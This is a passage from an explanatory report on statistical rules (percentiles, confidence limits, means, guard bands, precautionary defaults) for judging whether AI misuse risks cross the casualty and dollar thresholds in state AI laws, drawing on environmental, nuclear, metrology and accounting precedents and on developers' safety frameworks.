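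The bulletin's example has 15 soil samples with between 10 and 1,300 milligrams of chromium per kilogram, and an average of about 175. The upper confidence limit for the average is 502 if the concentrations follow a lognormal distribution, which EPA considers the right assumption here, and 325 if they follow a normal distribution. If the cleanup level were 400, the site would fail under the lognormal assumption and pass under the normal one. The 95th percentile of the same lognormal distribution is about 620. More samples would bring the confidence limit down toward the true average, but the 95th percentile would stay near the top of the distribution.

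EPA uses an average because most of its health criteria concern long-term average doses, and a person who moves around a site is exposed to roughly the average concentration over time. Where short, high doses are the main danger, it tells assessors that they should generally estimate peak concentrations instead. The thresholds in the AI laws apply to the harm from a single incident, which is closer to a peak than to a lifetime average. A confidence limit on the mean is therefore a poor test for the legal threshold, even though it is suitable for assessing contaminated soil.

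The same bulletin's version of the worst credible case is the "reasonable maximum exposure," defined as "the highest exposure that could reasonably be expected to occur." Superfund decisions are based on this exposure, which the bulletin places at the high end of the range without giving a percentile. The American launch regulations use similar words but also state the probability that "reasonably expected" stands for. If no probability is stated, two analysts can disagree about what is credible without either making a mistake.

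The three meanings can lead to different decisions about the same attack. For the confidence limits in the table, we assume, unrealistically, that the analyst has records of 200 comparable attacks whose results match each scenario's distribution.

| Meaning of "upper bound" | Scenario A | Scenario D |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of severity | 100 casualties: covered | 0: left out |
| 95% upper confidence limit on the mean | about 37: left out | about 500: covered |
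| Worst credible case | depends on the analyst's judgment | 10,000 if success is credible, otherwise 0 |

With only ten records, the confidence limits would be very different. The limit for A would typically be above 50, and the developer would cover it. For D, there is a 74% chance that all ten recorded attacks would have failed, and a limit calculated from ten zeros is zero. EPA describes a similar danger with soil, where the calculated limit can fall below the true average if the sampling misses the most contaminated part of a site.

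EPA has continued to use Superfund's approach. EPA's *Calculating Upper Confidence Limits for Exposure Point Concentrations at Hazardous Waste Sites* (2002) added alternative calculation methods, and EPA (2014) based its groundwater guidance on both earlier documents.

### Guard bands

The closest formal model for the upper-bound rule is in OIML's guide to measurement and legal limits (JCGM 106). The guide defines the tolerance limit as the highest true value an item is allowed to have, and the acceptance limit as the highest measured value an inspector will pass. When the acceptance limit is lower, the gap between them is a guard band, which protects against measurement error.

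In *A method to consider a maximum admissible risk in decision-making procedures*, Ferrero, Jetti and colleagues (2023) give an example in which water may contain at most 50 milligrams of a pollutant per liter, and the laboratory's measurements have a standard uncertainty of 5 milligrams per liter.

1. The laboratory sets a guard band of two standard uncertainties, which is 10 milligrams per liter.
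2. It subtracts the guard band from the tolerance limit, so the acceptance limit is 40.
3. It passes the water only if the reading is 40 or less.

At a reading of 40, the legal limit is two standard deviations away, and 2.28% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the chance of passing water that is really over the limit is at most 2.28%. The upper-bound rule allows a 5% chance, which would require a guard band of only 8.2 (1.645 × 5) and let the laboratory pass readings up to 41.8. With no guard band, the laboratory would pass a reading of 50, where the chance of a mistake would be 50%.

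For a lognormal severity estimate, the guard band is a ratio. Scenario A's 95th percentile is five times its median, so the rule excludes an attack with that spread only if its median is 10 casualties or fewer (50 ÷ 5). The corresponding limit is 12.5 casualties with C's spread and 2.5 with B's. All three scenarios have medians above these limits.

The guide uses "consumer's risk" for the probability of passing a bad item and "producer's risk" for the probability of rejecting a good one. These correspond to missed risks and false inclusions. In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes electrical resistors, about 10% of which are out of specification. The manufacturer tests each one and applies a small guard band. Out of 100 resistors, 84 pass, one of which is bad, and 16 fail, seven of which are good. A wider guard band would reject more resistors, both bad and good.

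A guard band can also lie on the other side of the legal limit, as when police allow for radar error before issuing a speeding ticket. In the water example, the laboratory would then report a violation only above 60. An equivalent rule for the AI laws would cover a risk only if the 5th percentile of severity were above 50 casualties. None of the four scenarios would qualify, even though C has a 71% chance of exceeding the threshold. This lower-bound rule lets the developer leave out a risk unless there is evidence that it is large, whereas the upper-bound rule requires evidence that it is small.

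Laboratories also work with standards that set a limit but no decision rule. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, says that many published test standards lack such a rule, and tells laboratories to agree on one with the customer before testing. Some of its sample rules include a third outcome between pass and fail, which is to test again. A developer could similarly require more research on every estimate that straddles the threshold, but it would still need a rule for the meantime and for estimates that research can't narrow enough.

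### Where the measurement analogy fails

OIML's guide is meant for a measurable property with essentially one true value, such as the amount of mercury in a water sample. An attack that hasn't happened has no true number of casualties. Some of the spread in an estimate like A reflects ignorance, for example about how toxic an agent is, and further research could reduce it. The rest reflects differences between possible attacks, such as the wind or the size of the crowd, and would remain even if the analyst knew everything about the agent.

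The 5% in an upper-bound rule is also only as reliable as the judgment behind the interval, which may be too narrow. Nobody can check an interval for hypothetical attacks the way laboratories and manufacturers check their measurements. A laboratory tests its equipment against a known standard and corrects the errors it finds, so it has good grounds for stating an uncertainty of 5 milligrams per liter. A manufacturer can measure a batch again with a better device and count the bad parts that got through.

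### The 95/95 criterion in reactor safety

Nuclear engineers use computer models to assess whether a reactor's fuel rods could overheat. Water carries heat away from the rods, but if a rod gets too hot, the boiling changes, the water removes less heat, and the rod's surface can weaken or melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a standard for this that engineers call 95/95. Under the NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), there should be at least a 95% probability, at the 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod avoids this change in boiling during normal operation and foreseeable disturbances.

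The 95% probability sets the percentile, as in the upper-bound rule. The 95% confidence level accounts for the chance that engineers have estimated that percentile too low because they had a limited number of tests or simulations.

One way to satisfy both is to run a simulation 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and use the worst result. Each run has a 95% chance of falling at or below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The worst of the 59 results is therefore above the true 95th percentile with slightly more than 95% confidence. With 58 runs, the confidence would be just under 95%.

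An AI developer that simulated attacks could use the same method, but the extra caution would make some decisions depend on luck. In scenario D, there is an 83% chance that at least one of 59 simulated attacks succeeds, and the developer would then cover the risk even though the true 95th percentile is zero. With many thousands of runs, it could estimate the 95th percentile accurately and would leave D out. The confidence level accounts only for the limited number of runs, not for errors in the simulation itself.

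The NRC still applies the 95/95 standard. Its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* uses the standard to judge a statistical method, the final version of which the reactor company NuScale submitted in November 2023. It also notes an alternative, typical of boiling-water reactors, that requires at least 99.9% of the fuel rods to avoid the change in boiling.

NRC does not always require a confidence level. Its *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) covers accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water. The metal casing around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and NRC accepts a 95% probability of staying within that limit, given that the accident happens. If engineers assume a bell curve, they may add two standard deviations to the expected temperature, rather than the 1.645 needed to reach the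 95th percentile, to allow for doubt about the distribution.

NRC says it chose 95% mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice in this field. It had already accepted that figure for other calculations, including those for the change in boiling. It did not derive the figure by weighing the harm of missing a risk against the burden of wrongly including one. The nuclear precedent therefore shows that a 95th-percentile rule is workable, but it is weak evidence that 95% is the right figure for AI.

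### Compounded conservatism

The main technical objection to upper-bound rules is that analysts can overstate the bound. When an estimate is a product of several factors, a cautious analyst may use a high value for each. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, points out that when the factors are independent, multiplying their upper percentiles gives a higher percentile of the result than the analyst intended. This effect, compounded conservatism, is also called "creeping safety."

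The size of the effect is easy to calculate for lognormal factors, because multiplying them means adding their logarithms. Suppose there are n independent factors and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of s. Each 95th percentile is 1.645s above its median on the logarithmic scale, so together they are n × 1.645s above the median of the product. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm, however, is only √n × s, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

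standard deviations above the median = 1.645 × √n

For three factors this is 2.85, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

| Number of factors | Percentile of the product | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 5% |
| 2 | 99th | 1% |
| 3 | 99.8th | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.99th | 0.01% |

A developer that multiplied three 95th percentiles would think it was including risks with at least a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, but its actual cutoff would be about 0.2%. That cutoff would be right if missing a catastrophic risk were more than 450 times as bad as wrongly including one, compared with 19 times for a 5% cutoff.

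The casualty estimate for Scenario A could be the product of three such factors. Suppose the median estimates are that 2,000 people are in the area, 10% of them are exposed, and 10% of those exposed suffer serious harm, which makes 20 casualties. If the three factors are equally uncertain, each has a 95th percentile about 2.5 times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives about 325 casualties, although the 95th percentile for A is 100. Multiplying the three 5th percentiles gives about 1 casualty, although the 5th percentile for A is 4.

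The developer covers A with either figure, but the error can change the decision for smaller attacks. If an attack has a median of 5 casualties and the same spread, its true 95th percentile is 25, so the developer should leave it out. Multiplying the high values gives 81, which would lead the developer to cover an attack with less than a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold.

The remedy is to use the whole distribution of each factor in the calculation and take the percentile only once, at the end. Analysts usually do this by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If 10,000 results are sorted from smallest to largest, the 9,500th is approximately the 95th percentile. The developer can then keep the upper-bound rule and apply the 5% bar it intended.

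The simulation must account for factors that tend to be high together. A crowded place, for example, may have both more people in the area and a larger share of them exposed. If the logarithms of the three factors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give about the 97.8th percentile of the product. With perfect correlation, it would give exactly the 95th, with no compounding. EPA's conditions for Monte Carlo studies require analysts to discuss and account for moderate and strong correlations, and to report the distribution of every input and output.

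American reactor regulation went through a similar change. The 1974 rules for emergency cooling calculations required deliberately pessimistic methods. Later research showed that fuel temperatures in an accident would be much lower than calculated. The rules restricted how some plants could operate, and the NRC concluded that they also drew staff and money away from safety matters toward analyses "with assumptions known to be nonphysical." In 1988 it amended the regulation to let companies use realistic models if they measured the overall uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The older method remained available. If inflated estimates filled an AI developer's framework with minor risks, they could likewise draw its limited safety staff away from more serious ones.

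NRC still accepts a conservative value where engineers can establish only an upper bound for part of a model, or where the simplification hardly affects the result. An analyst of AI attacks might have only an upper bound for one factor, such as how much a model would help an inexperienced attacker. The analyst could reasonably fix that factor at a high value and simulate the rest, but would have to disclose this because the final figure would be higher than a true 95th percentile.

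Multiplying high values can also save work. If the three factors follow a joint lognormal distribution, the product of their 95th percentiles is never below the 95th percentile of their product, however the factors are correlated. If multiplying the 95th percentiles gives 30 casualties, the developer can leave the attack out without running a simulation.

With other distributions, the shortcut can instead underestimate the upper bound. Suppose three independent factors are multiplied to estimate casualties, and the result is usually 5, but each factor has a 3% chance of being 100 times its usual value. The 95th percentile of each factor is its usual value, so multiplying the three percentiles gives 5 casualties. But the chance that at least one factor is 100 times higher is 8.7%, so the true 95th percentile is 500. A developer who ran a full simulation would therefore cover this attack.

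## Rules based on the median, the most likely value or the mean

A developer that finds the upper-bound rule too cautious can compare the threshold with its best estimate instead. However, "best estimate" can mean at least three different numbers: the median, the mean, or the most likely value, which is the number of casualties at the peak of the distribution. These coincide in a symmetric bell curve. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is above the median and the most likely value is below it, and all three move apart as the spread σ grows:

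most likely value = median × e^(−σ²)

| Best estimate | A | B | C | D | Scenarios above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 8 | 1 | 39 | 0 | none |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | C |
| Mean | 32 | 105 | 114 | 300 | B, C, D |

The best estimate for B ranges from 1 to 105 casualties, depending on whether it is the distribution's median, most likely value or mean. A and B have the same median, but B's mean is more than three times A's.

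The most likely value is the weakest candidate. A developer that used it with casualties on an ordinary scale would leave out all four scenarios, including C, which has a 71% chance of exceeding the threshold. The most likely value also depends on the scale, while the median does not. C's distribution peaks at 39 on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is a bell curve that peaks at the median, 80. The threshold lies between the two, so the developer could include or exclude C by changing the scale.

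Engineers use "best estimate" in another sense. In the NRC's guidance on emergency cooling, a "best-estimate" calculation uses a realistic model, and the result still has to meet the temperature limit with 95% probability. A safety framework that is meant to use best estimates therefore has to specify which statistic that means.

### When the mean and the median disagree

For a lognormal estimate, the mean is above the threshold when median × e^(σ²/2) is greater than T. Solving for the spread gives

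σ > √(2 × ln(T ÷ median))

With a median of 20, the mean reaches the threshold of 50 when the spread is 1.35, which is the square root of twice the natural logarithm of 50/20. A's spread is 0.98, so its mean is below the threshold. B's is 1.82, so its mean is above it. An estimate with a spread of 1.35 would have a 90% interval from about 2 to 185 casualties. If research lowered the top of B's interval from 400 to below 185 without changing the median, a developer using the mean rule could stop covering B.

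The mean of a lognormal distribution is never below its median, so the mean rule covers every lognormal risk that the median rule covers. With other distributions, the median rule can cover a risk that the mean rule misses. If an attack has a 60% chance of hurting 60 people and otherwise hurts nobody, the median is 60 but the mean is 36.

The mean rule is also related to the exceedance probability. In a lognormal distribution the mean is σ/2 standard deviations above the median, so

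the mean is above T exactly when P(X > T) is greater than 1 − Φ(σ/2)

This is an exceedance rule whose bar falls as the uncertainty grows.

| Scenario | Bar implied by the mean rule | Exceedance probability | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 17% | no |
| B | 18% | 31% | yes |
| C | 34% | 71% | yes |

In the cost-of-error formula, using the mean rule amounts to treating a missed risk as about 2.2 times as bad as a false inclusion for A's spread and 4.5 times as bad for B's. The ratio is higher for B because its casualties could be much further above the threshold.

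When σ is greater than 3.29, the implied bar drops below 5% and the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so the mean rule can cover a risk that the upper-bound rule leaves out. Such a distribution is extremely wide, with a 95th percentile more than 220 times the median. The two rules would then give different answers only if the median were below about 0.2 casualties, in which case the attack usually hurts nobody. D is a case of this kind, although it is not lognormal.

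### The case for the median

The median rule treats missing a catastrophic risk and wrongly including a lesser one as equally bad, which is hard to defend when the first error may lead to deaths and the second wastes money and staff time.

A better argument for the median rule is that the median barely depends on assumptions about extreme outcomes. Suppose two analysts agree that an attack would most probably cause around 20 casualties, but one gives it A's spread and the other B's. They reach the same decision under the median rule but disagree under the mean rule, because of rare outcomes for which neither has much evidence. A developer that wanted to leave the risk out could lower the mean by giving less weight to those outcomes, and outsiders would struggle to show that it was wrong. To move the median below 50, it would have to argue that the attack would probably hurt no more than 50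 people, a claim outsiders would notice more easily.

The drawback of this stability is that the median is unaffected by anything that happens less than half the time. D would have a median of zero even if its chance of success were 49% instead of 3% and success killed a million people. This is a serious defect for a law about catastrophes, which are usually the less likely outcome.

### The case for the mean

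Unlike an exceedance rule, the mean reflects how large the harm could be as well as how likely it is. D's mean of 300 would fall to about 1.5 if a successful attack hurt only 51 people.

A more formal argument is based on costs. Suppose that the harm from a missed risk grows in proportion to the number of casualties, instead of being fixed as it is in the cost-of-error formula. Let c be the cost of covering the risk, v the value of preventing one casualty, r the share of casualties that the plan would prevent, and a the chance that the attack happens while the plan is in force.

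1. If the developer covers the risk, it pays c.
2. If the developer leaves the risk out, the expected harm that the plan would have prevented is a × r × v × E[X], where E[X] is the mean severity.
3. Covering the risk is cheaper when E[X] > c ÷ (a × r × v).

The shape of the distribution has dropped out, and only the mean matters. Minimizing expected cost therefore leads to a rule on expected harm.

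The bar that minimizes cost depends on how likely the attack is, so it need not be 50 casualties. Suppose covering a risk costs $2 million, the plan would prevent a tenth of the casualties, and preventing a casualty is worth $4 million. If the attack has a 10% chance, the bar is 50 and the developer should cover B, C and D. If the attack is certain, the bar is 5 and the developer should cover A too. If the chance is 1%, the bar is 500 and the developer should cover none of them. The legislatures chose 50 to describe the size of one incident, so it matches the cost-minimizing bar only by coincidence.

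A developer might count only the casualties from incidents above the legal threshold, since the statutes do not concern smaller ones. The expected harm would then be about 17 casualties for A, 95 for B, 105 for C and 300 for D. With a bar of 50, the decisions would stay the same.

### How much the mean depends on the worst outcomes

The main objection to the mean is that it depends heavily on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. In scenario B, the worst 5% of outcomes average about 1,200 casualties and account for 57% of the mean. The share is about 25% in A and 21% in C. In D, the whole mean comes from a 3% chance of success. If that chance were 0.4%, the mean would be 40 and the developer could leave the attack out. Few experts could tell those two probabilities apart for an attack nobody has tried.

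Scenario A shows how much the mean can depend on the tail. Suppose the lognormal is correct up to its 95th percentile, 100 casualties, but beyond it the chance of exceeding a given number falls more slowly. If doubling the number of casualties cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, A's mean is 34, close to the original 32. If doubling the number divides the chance by only 2.3, the mean is 54 and the developer has to cover A. If doubling the number cuts the chance by half or less, the mean is infinite. In practice the number of people within reach of an attack limits the casualties, but the mean then depends mostly on where the analyst sets that limit.

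The objection is weaker when the analyst can show that the tail doesn't change the decision. For B, the developer can count every outcome above the 95th percentile as exactly 400 casualties, the lowest value it could have. The mean is still 65, so B is above the threshold whatever the tail looks like. For A, the developer can calculate how severe the tail would have to be for the mean to reach 50. The worst 5% of outcomes would have to average about 520 casualties, compared with 163 under the lognormal. Experts can then discuss whether an average of 520 is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on an entire distribution.

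Switching to the median doesn't remove the uncertainty about extreme outcomes either. It too requires an assumption, namely that how far these outcomes lie above the middle doesn't matter, which is risky when the law is about extreme outcomes.

The mean has a practical advantage when an estimate is a product of independent factors. Multiplying the factors' means gives the mean of the product, so the result avoids compounded conservatism. If the factors are correlated, multiplying their means can give the wrong answer. For example, if the three factors behind A (people in the area, share exposed and share harmed) had a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the mean would be 52 instead of 32, and an analyst who multiplied the three means would leave out a risk that is above the threshold.

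### Accounting rules for losses given as a range

Accountants have long had to turn ranges into single numbers. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit may know only that it will pay between $4 million and $100 million, but it must record one figure in its accounts.

Under US accounting rules, once a loss meets the tests for being recorded, the company records the amount in the range that is a better estimate than the others. If no amount is, it records the minimum, as Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* explains. In a worked example in PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for drug and life-science companies, the company has no better estimate within the range, so it records the minimum of $15 million and must disclose the nature and amount of what it recorded. The Financial Accounting Standards Board clarified how to use ranges in 1976, according to Deloitte's *History of Guidance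 on Contingencies*.

The international rules give a different answer. IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, the standard that companies in many other countries follow, requires the "best estimate" and then defines it differently for different situations:

- For a large number of similar items, such as product warranties, the company uses the mean. In the standard's example, 75% of products have no defects, 20% have minor defects and 5% have major ones. Repairs would cost 1 million if every product had minor defects and 4 million if every product had major ones, so the provision is 400,000.
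- For a continuous range in which every point is equally likely, it uses the midpoint.
- For a single obligation, the most likely outcome may be the best estimate. If the other outcomes are mostly higher, the company has to use a higher figure, but the standard does not specify how much higher.

For the lawsuit, the American fallback gives $4 million and the international midpoint gives $52 million. The same rules give 4 and 52 for A's interval of 4 to 100 casualties, and these are on opposite sides of the legal threshold. The midpoint is a poor estimate for A because A's outcomes are not equally likely, but an analyst who had only the two ends of the range might use it. A developer that adopted the American fallback would never cover a risk whose estimate straddles the threshold, because the lower end is always below it.

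The international standard also explains when a mean is most useful. A company with thousands of warranties will pay something close to the mean, because good and bad luck average out, but a company with a single obligation may never pay an amount near it. An obligation shaped like D, with a 3% chance of a large payment, would not qualify for a provision, because the standard requires payment to be more likely than not. With 23 such independent obligations, however, the chance of at least one payment passes 50%, and the company would have to make a provision for the group.

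The AI laws concern single incidents, so a developer might argue that the rule for single obligations is the closer analogy. A regulator that oversees many developers and many possible attacks is more like the warranty seller, and the mean is more useful to it for estimating total expected harm.

Accounting is a limited guide. A figure that is too high or too low misleads investors, and under the IFRS Foundation standard, uncertainty does not justify "a deliberate overstatement of liabilities." For AI risks, the two errors differ much more in seriousness. The standard may also change. According to the *Cover paper* of the International Accounting Standards Board, the board proposed amendments in November 2024 and was still considering responses in 2026.

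### Mean values in nuclear regulation

The NRC judges some reactor calculations by the 95th percentile, but it uses means when a power company asks to change a licensed plant. Its regulatory guide *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* compares the resulting increase in the frequency of core damage with numerical guidelines. An increase below one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the agency considers the change only if the plant's total frequency is reasonably shown to be below one in 10,000. It would not normally consider a larger increase.

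The guide says the mean is the appropriate measure for the first comparison because of how the agency developed the guidelines. To calculate the mean, analysts put a probability distribution on each uncertain input, such as the failure rate of a valve, and carry these distributions through the model. They have to account for when the same uncertain number appears in several places, because this correlation can raise the mean, as it did in scenario A.

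This supports the mean rule less than it seems to, because core damage is a defined event and the NRC averages over uncertainty about how often it happens, not over the number of people it would hurt. The equivalent for the AI laws is an exceedance rule that averages several estimates of the probability of exceeding the legal threshold. Suppose three equally credible models estimate a 1%, 2% and 30% chance that an attack would cause more than 50 casualties. The mean is 11%, so a developer with a 10% bar would cover the attack, even though two of the three estimates are far below 10%.

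The NRC also has a reply to the objection about tails. It considers mean values adequate for uncertainty about inputs, but not for uncertainty about whether the model is right or complete. For the second kind, a company has to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. The NRC treats the boundaries between its categories as approximate and reviews a request more closely when the result is near one. A developer using the mean rule could do the same with scenario A, whose mean is 32, below the threshold, under one reasonable set of assumptions but above the threshold under another.

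Early proposals for American nuclear safety goals came closer to a rule on expected casualties. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, describes a 1980 proposal by the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee set limits on expected deaths, partly because an expected value reflects some of the uncertainty in the estimate. It also used a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

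If the coefficient is an exponent, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each. Scenario A would then be as bad as a certain loss of about 36 people, compared with 32 under the ordinary mean. The exponent would have to be about 1.9 to bring A up to the threshold of 50. So moderate aversion to large accidents makes little difference to A, and B, C and D are already above the threshold without it.

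The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed its own goals in 1981, including a limit of 0.1 deaths a year for each 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity. It stated the limit as a mean and cautioned that a higher limit would be appropriate for more conservative estimates. This principle is useful for the AI laws too, because a limit of 50 is much stricter if the developer compares it with a 95th percentile rather than a mean.

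### Expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

The idea of using expected harm for AI thresholds predates the state laws. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed that AI companies defined their limits by what a model can do, and examined limits on the likelihood and severity of harm instead. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), by Anterola, Ball and colleagues, they recommended expected harm as the measure for misuse risks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues then tried to put that recommendation into practice.

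The 2026 paper looks for common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check at every company. For each type of attack, it calculates

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

and adds up the extra harm due to AI across all types. Because the result is a yearly figure, it does not depend on whether failed attempts count as incidents.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add to each. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six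 of ten trials run by Britain's AI Security Institute, so they give each of the 5,000 extra attempts a 60% chance of success. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the company's servers.

The paper then multiplies the harm by a factor for each way of releasing the model and compares the results with $1 billion, the figure in the state laws.

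| Release condition | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access through the company's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
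| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The first three conditions stay above $1 billion across the whole interval. For public access, this would change only if the baseline were below about $7.4 billion, and losses reported to the FBI alone were $16.6 billion in 2024. Access for vetted customers stays below $1 billion, but that result depends on factors that Anterola and colleagues chose without measuring them. If vetting let through about three times as much harm as they assume, the central figure would reach $1 billion.

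The tenfold interval covers only uncertainty about the baseline. The extra attempts and their division among attack types are also the paper's own assumptions, but the calculation does not include uncertainty about them. It also leaves out AI that helps defenders, which could lower the total, though about $18 billion would remain even if defenders canceled out all the extra harm from simple, high-volume attacks. Nor does it include any help to existing attackers. If AI also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, it would add another $20 billion.

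The biggest difficulty for the state laws, which Anterola and colleagues point out, is that their figures are yearly totals, while the legal threshold applies to a single incident. Most of the total comes from large numbers of small crimes such as phishing. A million thefts of $10,000 each add up to $10 billion, but none comes near the threshold. The paper therefore uses $1 billion only as a rough reference point, and a result above it does not mean that a model poses a catastrophic risk under the laws. The baseline is also broader than the legal definition, because it includes spending on cyber defense as well as losses.

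Only two of the paper's ten types of attack have an average loss above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise of strategic national systems, at $10 billion. With the assumed figures for public access, AI would add a successful attack of either type about once every 380 years. Together, the two types account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

But some attacks can exceed the threshold even when the average loss is below it. The paper estimates an average loss of $500 million for attacks through software suppliers and implies that AI would add about one successful attack every three years. If those losses followed a lognormal distribution with σ equal to 1, about 12% of them would exceed $1 billion, or roughly one every 25 years. A developer that applied the mean rule to each type of attack would exclude supplier attacks, although they would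 cross the legal threshold far more often than the two types the rule included. To apply the property limb, the developer would need the distribution of losses from a single attack, which the paper does not estimate.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the simulated network attack was distinguishable from zero. To guard against a lucky result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement adds no protection against luck.

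For biological attacks, they propose the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, which would fit the laws' casualty threshold. They don't assign values to the number of attempts or the harm per attack because they consider the evidence too limited to support a quantitative threshold.

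## Precautionary defaults when no probability can be defended

For some attacks, nobody can produce a severity distribution that they could defend to outside experts. Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem with biological attacks. A developer in the same position can't apply an exceedance rule, a percentile rule or a mean rule, but it still has to decide whether its framework covers the attack. Under a precautionary default, it can decide without a probability by covering the risk unless specified evidence rules it out.

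Suppose a model might help someone contaminate a town's water supply by a method nobody has tried. One expert thinks the treatment plant would neutralize the contaminant, while another thinks several hundred people could fall seriously ill. Neither can defend a probability of more than 50 casualties. Under a precautionary default, the developer covers the attack now and can stop covering it later if, for example, tests show that ordinary treatment destroys the contaminant.

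### What a default has to specify

The trigger is the condition under which the default applies, such as the lack of a defensible distribution. Without a trigger, the default would override even good estimates. Scenarios A to D have distributions, so a developer would not need a default for them. If the analyst withdrew the probabilities and kept only the outcomes considered possible, the developer would have to cover all four scenarios, including D, because each attack could hurt more than 50 people.

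A precautionary default puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer loses when evidence is missing. If nobody has studied an attack on a water supply, for example, the risk stays in the safety plan, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would leave it out. A developer that wants a shorter plan therefore has a reason to pay for research. American courts have let regulators make protective assumptions when the science is uncertain, but a developer can adopt a default without waiting for a regulator.

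The developer should also state in advance what evidence would lift the default. The strongest evidence is a physical limit on the harm. If an attack can reach only the people in one room, and the room holds 30, casualties can't exceed a threshold of 50. Evidence that a necessary step in the attack cannot work is just as strong. A test that found no danger is weaker evidence, and it should count only if it would probably have detected a real danger.

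In practice, "ruled out" means that the chance is too small to matter, because developers could hardly ever lift a default if they had to prove the outcome impossible. Every default therefore contains a probability cutoff, stated or not. If experts treat anything under 1% as ruled out, the default works much like an exceedance rule with a 1% cutoff. But the experts only have to agree that the chance is below 1%, which is easier than agreeing on what it is. If they can't agree, the developer covers the risk.

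Finally, the default needs a date or an event that prompts a review. Otherwise a provisional decision can stay in force only because nobody looks at it again.

### How AI developers have used defaults

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used defaults to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stricter protections for models that reach them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one set of protections, the ASL-3 Standard, which the company first applied to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. These protections make it harder to steal the model or use it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

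Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard before determining whether the model needed it. Its policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition works like a guard band, because a model must be clearly below the threshold to avoid the stricter standard. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it expected that a model in the near future might. Acting early also gave it time to refine the protections before it needed them.

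Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding. It also ruled out the need for protections stricter than ASL-3, so the default raised the model's protections by only one level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at its High level, and during development too for a model at its Critical level. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* put ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, at this level although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it belonged there. OpenAI gave the same explanation, almost word for word, when it classified the reasoning version of GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing requests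 that might be meant to help make a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review.

*Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommended the approach as a model for other developers.

More than a year later, OpenAI was still classifying a much stronger model on a precautionary basis. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on human experts' scores. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated a cautious score that counts refusals as successes.

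| Test | Threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

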